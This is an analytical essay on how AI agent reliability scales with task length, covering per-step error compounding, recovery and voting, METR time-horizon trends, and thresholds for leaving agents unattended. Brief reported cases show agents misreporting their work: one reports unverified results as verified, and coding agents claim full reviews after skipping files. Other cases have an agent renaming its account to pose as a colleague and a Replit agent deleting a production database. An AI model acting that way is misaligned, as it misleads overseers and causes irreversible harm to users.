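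A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the random-task version, since its curve uses every attempt at tasks of each length, easy or hard. For what he thought was Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gave a horizon of 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's gave 42 minutes. Moss accepted that it was wrong to say METR measured the typical-task horizon, but doubted that METR's figure measured the random-task horizon either. A statistician who works with METR said he had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figures were so low because Moss's analysis treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. By his rough count, only 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

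The 50% horizons are also uncertain, but less so. METR's note on limitations says their error bars have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, and its writer could not say whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In a preprint of October 2026, Pranay Mahendrakar argued that the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account of failure is right, whereas every forecast at high reliability depends on it. According to Zhao, Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish the spread of success rates across individual tasks. If an agent had a 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks, this would show whether it had an even chance on each task or could reliably complete half of them.

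## Recovery, checking and voting

An agent that writes a faulty line of code can often run the program, read the error message and correct the line, losing only time. The formula p^n counts such a run as a failure because it relies on the argument's first premise, that a long task succeeds only if every step succeeds. That premise is too strict for much of the work agents do.

Suppose an agent makes an error on a share 1 − p of its steps, and the agent or its scaffold notices and repairs a share r of those errors before they ruin the task. We can call r the recovery rate. The errors that survive then occur at an effective rate of:

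(1 − p)(1 − r)

The rate of unrepaired errors replaces 1 − p in the formula for horizon length. An agent with 95% per-step reliability makes an average of five errors in every 100 steps. If it repairs 80% of them, one remains. Its 50% horizon then rises from 13.5 steps to 69, the same as if the model's per-step reliability had improved from 95% to 99%. Raising the recovery rate from 80% to 90% halves the remaining errors and doubles the horizon to 138 steps.

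Better checking can therefore produce the whole effect the argument describes without making the model more accurate on a single step. A developer might achieve this by having the scaffold run a set of tests after every edit. A benchmark of single answers would show no improvement, because the model would still get 95% of them right. Gains in accuracy and checking also multiply. If a new model makes half as many errors and the share it fails to catch also halves, it can finish tasks four times as long.

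The calculation assumes that checking never spoils correct work, but it sometimes does. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a paper that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, found that models sometimes did worse after reconsidering their reasoning without outside feedback. Even rare damage matters, because correct steps greatly outnumber errors. If the agent above repairs 80% of its errors but ruins 1% of its correct steps, its effective error rate is almost 2% and its horizon is 35 steps instead of 69.

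### The reply to LeCun

In LeCun's diagram of branching text, a token that leaves the tree of correct answers can never lead back into it. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objected that models do recover. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. The commenter granted that each extra token can only add to the text's total log-likelihood loss (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the whole text), but an improbable text can still end in the right answer.

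This objection mainly changes the meaning of LeCun's e. If a text that contains a mistake and its correction still counts as correct, e becomes an effective error rate that counts only the wrong tokens from which the model never recovers. The chance of success, (1 − e)^n, still falls towards zero as the text gets longer if some errors remain fatal. But LeCun's conclusion that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign no longer follows, because checks and retries can lower e without changing the model.

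Sinha and colleagues call self-correction promising for tasks where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo. In their running-sum experiments, asking a model to verify its own answers reduced self-conditioning but did not eliminate it.

### Errors that wait to be found

A single recovery rate leaves out timing. An error may remain in an agent's notes for many steps before anyone notices it, and can do damage in the meantime. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a small model of this in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error that could still be repaired, or irreversibly failed. In the paper's example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly.

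If the agent never repairs errors, about 11% of runs avoid irreversible failure through 100 steps, and more than half of those contain an unrepaired error. If each step of a run with an error also has a 25% chance of repairing it, about 64% of runs avoid irreversible failure, and nearly all of those are free of errors after 100 steps. These numbers are illustrative and weren't measured on real agents.

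The share of errors that the agent eventually repairs depends on the chance of repair at each step relative to the chance that the damage becomes permanent. If those chances are 25% and 5%, the recovery rate is 25/30, or 83%, and the effective error rate is about 0.5%. Doubling the chance of repair raises the recovery rate to 91%, and so does halving the chance of permanent damage. A scaffold that makes an agent wait before it deletes files or sends messages can therefore help as much as one that finds errors sooner.

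*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) extends this approach to whole runs using a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. It sorts an agent's behaviour into states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, then estimates how often each state leads to another, to success or to fatal failure. In the simplest version, if each step has a 6% chance of finishing the task and a 2% chance of fatal failure, the agent eventually succeeds 75% of the time.

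The step count in the Markov chain is the number of steps the agent is allowed to take, so raising it can only help. In p^n, n is the number of steps the task requires, so raising it lowers the chance of success. An agent with room for retries may take 80 steps on a 20-step task and still finish it.

The evidence for the Markov model comes from controlled traces imitating seven agent designs. Chains fitted to half of the traces predicted the success rates in the other half to within about five percentage points. That supports the fitting method, but real agents may not behave like Markov chains. For instance, an agent that makes more errors after seeing its earlier ones would violate the Markov assumption unless the states recorded those errors.

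### Voting on each step

Another way to catch errors is to perform each step several times and take the majority answer. The mathematician John von Neumann developed this idea in 1952 lectures on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. He proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of lines and passing it through components that output the majority value. Those components could fail too, so the method worked only if failures were rare enough.

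If an agent makes three independent tries at each step, each with 95% accuracy, at least two are right with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 99.3%. Taking the majority answer raises the 50% horizon from 13.5 steps to 95, about seven times as long, but requires three times as many tries. The table gives the 50% horizon in steps, assuming that tries are independent and, as the worst case, that wrong tries always agree.

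| Per-step reliability | One try | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 24 | 81 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 95 | 598 |
| 99% | 69 | 2,326 | about 70,000 |

Voting also magnifies gains in the underlying model. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% lengthens the horizon 5.1 times with one try per step, 24 times with three and almost 120 times with five. A majority of three fails only if at least two tries fail, so the error rate after voting is roughly proportional to the square of the original error rate. With five tries, it is roughly proportional to the cube.

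These numbers depend heavily on errors being independent across tries. Suppose that the model with 95% reliability always fails on 1% of steps and that its other errors are random. Three tries then give a horizon of 47 steps instead of 95, and more tries can't raise it above 69. An agent whose errors are all systematic gains nothing from repeated tries, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

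The same problem affects retries of a whole task. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. But if it always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest, extra attempts add nothing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that, in general, shared causes of failure can only lower the chance of at least one success. Occasional successes may give early warning of what later models will do reliably, but they don't help a user who can't tell which attempt succeeded.

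In tests by Sinha and colleagues, majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps that models could execute in one turn, and it did not match the gains from a larger model. They describe this evidence as preliminary. Correlated errors would explain the result, but so might the timing of the vote, since the models reported one total for many additions. For an agent with 95% per-step reliability on a 50-step job, voting on every step raises the success rate from 8% to 70%. If the agent instead does the whole job three times, the chance that at least two of the results are correct is less than 2%.

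### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting at every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

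Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that answer to the call for the next move. It completed all the moves without an error.

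If each call is right with probability p and all wrong calls agree, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At one error per thousand calls, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues report for short answers, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong decision in a billion. The chance of completing a million moves is then about 99.9%. Without voting, the same model would have a 50% horizon of about 693 moves, so voting extends its reach more than a thousandfold.

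Under the same assumptions, lower accuracy mostly increases the number of calls needed. A model that got 90% of moves right would need a lead of eight votes for a 95% chance of solving the puzzle, which takes about ten calls per move. It would make a hundred times as many errors as the more accurate model but need only about three times as many calls. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

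The run took more than three million calls to solve a puzzle that a few lines of ordinary code can solve. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how far execution could scale. They tried several models on samples of moves to find the cheapest for the full run. They estimate that choosing GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

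The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The next move depends only on the position of the disks and the previous move, so no call had to read a long history that might include old mistakes. Each move has one right answer under the supplied strategy, so simple software could count matching votes. The researchers could also compute the right answers in advance and measure the model's error rate before paying for the full run. In most jobs, someone has to work out the steps first, and two good answers to the same step may look different.

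Errors were close to independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict when very long or badly formatted answers were included. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. The system therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, which removed many of the shared errors.

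One move still needed 18 votes. In both of the sample wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it, the model misread a list of disks and took the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Both answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates and split the votes for wrong answers. If the model had given the same wrong answer more than half the time on even one of the million moves, more voting would have made failure more likely.

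In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had the model break problems into parts and vote on how to divide them. This method multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and reached the researchers' 95% target for six-digit numbers. People did not have to supply a strategy, but multiplication still has definite answers and a natural way to divide the work. The researchers leave open how many important problems can be divided into steps this small.

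### What agents do with their mistakes

Real agents sometimes repair their errors, but less often than they could. The early coding agent mentioned in the discussion of drift recovered from a failed edit 57.2% of the time. If that figure and its overall success rate of 90.5% cover the same set of edits, about 22% of first attempts failed, and retrying reduced the failure rate to 9.5%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports a study of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Anthropic's AI model Claude read each log and recorded where the fatal error occurred. In the larger of the two collections of logs, which supplied 88 runs, half of these errors occurred in the first fifth of the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two thirds of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 60 of those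 no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on, as when one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or their tools flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error after being restored.

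These figures can't give a recovery rate, because the study included only failed runs and so left out any in which agents repaired their errors and succeeded. It is therefore unsurprising that no repair worked fully. No human systematically checked the annotations. The more useful finding is that a better checker would have had a lot of evidence to use. The annotator judged that an independent reviewer would have seen and reached the error in 74% of runs, though nobody has rerun the agents with such a reviewer.

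Some failures had nothing to do with the model's accuracy. A search of 58 logs from one of the systems found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Developers could fix that fault without improving the model.

### More steps for the same model

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent gains from being allowed to work longer. Their benchmark has 200 tasks on live websites, such as planning a trip or comparing products across several shops. A run counts as perfect only if it meets every listed requirement, about six per task. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps, and 76.5% of the same tasks with a limit of 200.

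Repair accounts for only part of this gain. Of the runs with the lower limit, 39% reached it, and many of those were still making progress. But the agent did keep doing useful work late in its runs. Its average score per step was 1.06% with the lower limit and 1.08% with the higher one, which makes a steep decline in accuracy after step 100 unlikely.

The logs also contain clear cases of recovery. When a website refused access, Opus 4.6 sometimes found an archived copy of the page. In 23 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read information from the source code of product pages that failed to display. But shortcuts could backfire. In a task about clinical trials, Opus 4.6 had opened seven or eight of the relevant pages when it switched to fetching the data with a script. It never filled in the document and met none of the seven requirements.

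A larger step budget helps only an agent that can use the extra steps. On a set of 76 hard tasks, Opus 4.6's perfect completion rate rose from about 10% at 100 steps to 65% at 200. Qwen 3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had completed one task by step 100 and no more by step 200. It usually stopped before reaching the limit, often after switching between browser tabs without making progress. Jang and colleagues calculate that even if every Opus 4.6 run that hit the 200-step limit had eventually succeeded, its completion rate would have reached only 86%.

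### Quiet errors and irreversible acts

An agent can't repair an error it doesn't notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers made tools return faulty results. Agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when the tool gave an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Suppose an agent's errors are split evenly between these two kinds, and it flags them at these rates and repairs every error it flags. It would then repair 75% of its errors and could finish tasks four times as long as it could without repairs. Plausible wrong values would account for 82% of the remaining errors, so catching every error that comes with a message would lengthen its tasks by only another 22%.

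Checks can fail unnoticed. In another study cited there, coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the gap. A checker that relies on the agent's report would miss these gaps, but checking which files the agent opened would reveal them.

Other errors are easy to notice but impossible to undo. In one released log, an agent in a simulated company was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait but left the account renamed and the message sent.

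If one error in 20 can't be undone, the recovery rate can't exceed 95%, and repair can lengthen the tasks an agent can complete by at most a factor of 20. p^n still applies to the errors that can't be undone, and the only remedy is to prevent them or catch them before the agent acts. Retrying can also cause such errors. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, trying again may send the payment twice. In one benchmark described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, attaching an identifier to every request, so that the receiving service could recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

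## Thresholds for leaving an agent to work alone

An agent that sends a payment twice can cost its user more than a long series of correct payments earns. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent work alone has to weigh how much harm a failure does as well as how often one happens. The argument's fifth premise, that some uses of AI become possible only when agents reliably finish tasks of a given length, is about this decision.

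Suppose a finished job is worth V to the user, a failure that nobody catches costs L, and the agent succeeds with probability s. On average, an unattended run earns sV and loses (1 − s)L, so the user comes out ahead when:

s > L / (L + V)

If a failure costs nine times what a success earns, the user breaks even at a success rate of 90%. On a 50-step job, that requires per-step reliability of about 99.8%, compared with 98.6% for a 50% chance of success. An agent at 98.6% makes about six and a half times as many errors per step as one at 99.8%.

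| Cost of a failure relative to the value of a success | Success rate needed to break even | Per-step reliability needed on a 50-step job | Errors allowed per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 98.6% | 138 |
| 9 times | 90% | 99.79% | 21 |
| 99 times | 99% | 99.980% | 2 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 99.998% | 0.2 |

For a job of n steps, the highest per-step error rate the user can accept is about ln(1 + V/L) / n, where V is the gain from a success and L is the loss from a failure. When L is much larger than V, this is close to V / (L × n), so a loss ten times as large or a job ten times as long requires a tenfold cut in the error rate. The 98% success rate that METR's January note gives for some tasks corresponds to a loss from failure 49 times the gain from success.

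Ratios like that are realistic for some work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on. A routine change to a program is worth very little compared with that loss. But the user can reduce L, and so lower the success rate needed, without changing the agent, by keeping a recent backup or limiting what the agent may delete.

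### The price of checking

Users can also have a person check each result. Suppose a success is worth $100, an uncaught failure costs $900, and a check costs $20 and catches every failure. With checking, the agent is worth using if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. Leaving it unchecked is better only if the expected loss from failures, (1 − s) × $900, is less than the $20 cost of a check. That requires a success rate, s, above about 97.8%, which on a 50-step job means per-step reliability of about 99.96%.

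An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore earn nothing on average if left alone, but $70 a job with a checker. Cheaper checks make an agent useful sooner and also raise the success rate at which the user should stop checking. At $5 a check, the two thresholds are 5% and 99.4%. A check that costs more than $90 is never worth paying for, so the break-even rate is again 90%. If a $20 check misses half the failures, the user should stop paying for it once the agent succeeds 95.6% of the time.

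The calculation should also include the cost of running the agent, which can be hard to predict. Princeton reports that the tokens and compute agents use vary widely from run to run. For a cheap job, an occasional run that costs many times the usual amount could matter as much as an occasional failure.

### How steep the change is

On a 100-step task, raising per-step reliability from 97.7% to 99.9% raises the success rate from 10% to 90%. Someone who tracked only per-step reliability would see a gain of just over two percentage points, even though the agent had gone from nearly useless to fairly dependable.

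The agent's success rate rises gradually with each halving of its error rate. Five halvings take it from 10% to 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and then 93%. When errors are rare, halving the error rate changes a success rate of s to roughly the square root of s, so one halving can add at most 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%. This limit is the same for a job of 100 steps and a job of 10,000. A larger jump requires either a bigger improvement or an agent that doesn't follow the formula, like the models that counted perfectly up to some number of items and then began to guess.

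An agent's average profit per job rises steadily with its success rate. With the $100 gain and $900 loss above and no checker available, it passes zero at 90%. An agent that succeeds 89% of the time loses $10 a job on average, and one that succeeds 91% of the time earns $10. The two agents are almost equally good, but a user who decides by average profit would give every job to the second and none to the first. "Crossing a threshold" refers to this change in the user's decision. Most of the benefit comes from further improvement, as the average profit rises from $10 a job at 91% to $90 at 99%.

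Users also have different thresholds. Someone who wants a rough draft can delegate at 50%, while someone whose agent handles payroll may need 99.9%. If jobs were spread evenly over the rows of the table, each tenfold cut in errors would let agents do roughly one more row of jobs unattended, and the total amount of unattended work would grow steadily. For the total to jump, many users would need similar thresholds, or one decision would have to cover many jobs at once, as when a software company removes an approval step for all its customers on the same day. So the fifth premise holds for a single job, but it doesn't imply sudden changes across the whole economy.

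### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the gains were smooth and that all-or-nothing scoring made them look abrupt. Fogelson and colleagues build on this reasoning by applying p^n to tokens. If a grader gives credit for a ten-token answer only when every token is right, token accuracy of 50%, 70% and 90% gives scores of 0.1%, 2.8% and 35%. Scoring each token separately would show a steady rise from 50% to 90%.

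The choice of horizontal axis also affects how abrupt the improvement looks. According to Fogelson and colleagues, the all-or-nothing score follows a very gradual S-shaped curve when plotted against compute, but looks more abrupt when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

A sharp rise on a benchmark therefore doesn't by itself show that anything changed abruptly inside the model. People who think these jumps matter can accept this and reply that real tasks, too, are often useful only if every step is right. A payment doesn't reach the right account if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong. For the person sending it, a model that gets 99.9% of digits right is much more useful than one that gets 90% right, even if developers improved the accuracy gradually.

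I think the reply is right about payments but much weaker for work, such as a long report, that keeps most of its value despite a few mistakes.

Schaeffer and colleagues' point matters most for forecasting. On a test of 100 ten-token answers, models with token accuracy of 40% and 50% would both probably score zero, even though their token accuracy differs by ten percentage points. Someone who tracked token accuracy could anticipate the rise in test scores. But to predict when an agent will pass a particular user's threshold, a forecaster also needs to know how many steps the job has, whether errors are independent, and the per-step reliability to within a fraction of a percentage point.

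### Bounded and unbounded measures

Whether progress seems to level off also depends on the measure, as it did for the two engineers with coding agents. The success rate on a fixed job can't exceed 100%, but there is no upper limit on task length or on the number of "nines" in an agent's reliability, which is two at 99% and three at 99.9%.

Fogelson and colleagues apply this to competition between a developer whose compute spending grows exponentially and one with a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any bounded measure that rises smoothly with compute and never falls. But it lasts, and may widen, on an unbounded measure, unless that measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

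Suppose two agents both start with a 2% error rate per step. The leader's error rate halves every year and the follower's every two years. On a 50-step job, the leader is 17 points ahead after two years, with a success rate of 78% against 61%, but only 3 points ahead after ten. Over those eight years, the leader's 50% horizon grows from twice the follower's to 32 times. A user who needs 90% success on that job can delegate it to the leader after about three and a quarter years and to the follower after six and a half. After that, the choice of agent matters less and less to this user, but someone who always wants to delegate the longest possible job will keep choosing the leader.

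This has already happened in chess. Engines can keep getting stronger against one another, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. They also apply the idea to METR's time horizons by imagining a fixed-budget model that follows the trend more slowly from GPT-4 onwards. The model's horizon falls further and further behind the frontier, but its chance of completing tasks of a few minutes or hours eventually catches up. They describe these as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

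Some dangerous uses may also have fixed thresholds. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that once a model can reliably help someone automate a phishing campaign, further improvement may add little to the harm, and cheaper models may later reach the same point. Other quantities, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach, have no fixed limit. In a winner-takes-all contest, the threshold depends on how well the best rival performs, and a tiny lead may be enough to win.

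The harm from each failure can also change. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of misaligned behaviour that becomes rarer but does more harm each time, because more capable models can do more damage. The same could happen with ordinary errors if people give better agents more authority. If the failure rate halves each year while the harm per failure triples, the expected harm grows by half every year, even though the agent improves on every benchmark.

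### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report how often a model succeeds on one attempt. For repeated attempts, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Someone who leaves an agent to do the same job every night needs to know pass^k.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference on questions that most people find easy, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each containing close variants of one original question. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that, under the strict scoring rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all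 four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% under the strict rule. They solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they completely lacked the skill. The gap between the strict and lenient family scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent.

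Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent, a model with 96% accuracy will fail more than half of tasks with at least 17 steps, and one with 98% accuracy will fail more than half of those with at least 35. But the exam's results show that errors cluster. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors were independent, it would have earned credit for about 70% of the exam's families of 16 similar questions, but it earned credit for 92.4%. The model would therefore do much better on a job with 16 similar questions than on one with 16 questions from different families, where about 70% is still the right estimate.

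These scores don't transfer directly to agents. Kelly and colleagues chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts, so the exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text, so an agent that works only with code might be more consistent. The models also had no tools to check their answers. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models.

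### Testing an agent before trusting it

Requiring four successes in four runs shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. If that ratio holds, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an even chance of four straight successes on tasks of a little over four hours. Its average success rate on a single run of those tasks would be at most 84%, the rate at which four independent runs would all succeed half the time. A user who loses nine times as much from a failure as they gain from a success needs a 90% success rate to break even, and so would need still shorter tasks.

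But that user may be able to find out which tasks are safe to delegate. Suppose an agent always completes a third of its jobs, never completes another third, and has an even chance on the rest, much as GPT-5 did on tasks near its time horizon. On a job picked at random, it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds in one trial, its chance of succeeding on the next run of the same job rises to 83%. After two successes in a row, the chance is 90%, which is the break-even rate, and the agent would pass both trials on about 42% of jobs. If it had an even chance on every job, passing the trials would not change its odds on the next run.

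This works only if the job recurs in much the same form and a failed trial does no harm. For one-off jobs, the agent would have to recognise in advance which ones it was likely to fail. Princeton finds that agents' stated confidence now matches their average accuracy more closely, but that they have not consistently got better at predicting which tasks they will solve. If an agent succeeds at half its jobs and gives each one a 50% chance of success, its confidence is right on average but doesn't help the user choose between them.

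High thresholds also take a lot of evidence to confirm. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, a user needs to see 29 straight successes on independently chosen jobs. A 99% threshold takes 299, and a 99.9% threshold takes 2,995. Running the same few jobs many times provides weaker evidence, because repeated runs of one job tend to have the same result.

The need for so many tasks is one reason METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon. The newer set of results that Zhao analysed covers 228 tasks. Even if they were all of similar length and an agent completed every one, that would show only that its success rate was above about 98.7%. The tasks actually range from seconds to many hours, and far fewer of them are close to any particular length. A firm that runs thousands of similar jobs a month and records which ones fail could have better evidence about its own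 threshold than any public benchmark.

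## How task length has grown from one model to the next

METR has estimated time horizons for models going back to 2019, so the argument can be tested on actual improvements from one model to the next. If task length grows as per-step errors shrink, each new model should finish noticeably longer tasks than the last, even when its benchmark scores are only a few points higher.

METR (2026) fits this curve to each model's results:

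success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform*, an August 2025 forum post by tdo, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8. If a new model has the same β as its predecessor, both horizons grow by the same factor. If its β is lower, the 50% horizon can grow a lot while the 80% horizon hardly changes.

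### Doubling times

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also reported that an exponential curve fit those results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That means growth by a factor of about 7 a year instead of 4.6. Much of that drop in doubling time came from changing the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But the old suite also showed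 an acceleration, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

The new suite soon became too easy, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, describes it as nearly saturated. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated the new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

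In its update of 20 November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and put the task length for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that task length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, which works out to about tenfold growth a year. This isn't evidence of a further speed-up, because the January suite had given a shorter doubling time, 89 days, for models released since 2024. Most of the human completion times in the November suite are estimates.

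Models also failed to design useful AI evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgement improved somewhat. METR rated every model's evaluation design "clearly below the bar", then a year later rated that of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

### Four increments

The table compares four pairs of successive models on the January suite. The last column converts the growth in horizon into the benchmark score a new model would need if its predecessor scored 80%. The conversion uses the formula for tests whose items all have the same number of steps.

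| Older and newer model | Older model's 50% horizon in minutes (interval) | Newer model's 50% horizon in minutes (interval) | Growth | Equivalent rise from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March and November 2023 versions | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 1.0 times | to 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 | 60 (32–106) | 101 (58–170) | 1.7 times | to 88% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 121 (74–201) | 214 (117–480) | 1.8 times | to 88% |
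| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 320 (170–729) | 719 (318–3,960) | 2.2 times | to 91% |

The last three increments each roughly doubled the length of task, rather than increasing it tenfold or more. Each doubling would correspond to a rise of 8 to 11 points on the imaginary benchmark. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in August 2025 on an earlier view that there were fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year as developers expanded reinforcement learning. On that view, the horizon might perhaps reach eight hours by August. Progress did speed up, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 against 185 in 2024, but there were no very large jumps, even though several training runs were much bigger than GPT-4's.

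These growth factors depend on the tasks used to measure them. On METR's older suite, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 1.6 times as long as the March version's, and GPT-5 had one 1.5 times as long as o3's. These two increases are similar in size, but one of them disappears on the newer suite.

The two models' intervals overlap in every row, but growth is less uncertain than the overlap suggests. METR's intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Both models in a pair attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set would tend to shift both horizons in the same direction.

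The growth shown in the last row may be too low, because METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon before March 2026, when it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The size of the correction varied by model, and it cut some horizons by up to 20%. If it cut Opus 4.5's by the full 20%, the growth to Opus 4.6 would be 2.8 times.

### Predicting the horizon from a score

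Testing the argument directly requires both a benchmark score and a horizon for each model. In a reply to tdo, another forum user put the best score on SWE-bench, the set of software repairs, at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% after the release of GPT-5 in August. Under the conversion formula, that rise corresponds to a horizon 1.6 times as long. Over the same months, the longest horizon METR had measured rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to GPT-5's, which was 2.5 times as long on the older suite and 3.6 times as long on the newer one. The formula therefore underestimates the increase at 50% success.

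Faulty tasks could account for the difference. If a fifth of the SWE-bench tasks were unsolvable, the scores on the rest would be 80% and 94%, and the predicted growth would be 3.5 times. If a tenth were unsolvable, the predicted growth would be 1.9 times.

At 80% success, the formula does better without any correction. METR originally estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a 1.7-fold increase. However, estimates of such short horizons are sensitive to the fitting method. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the older suite, which were about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The 80% estimate had risen by a third, although the model's abilities had not changed.

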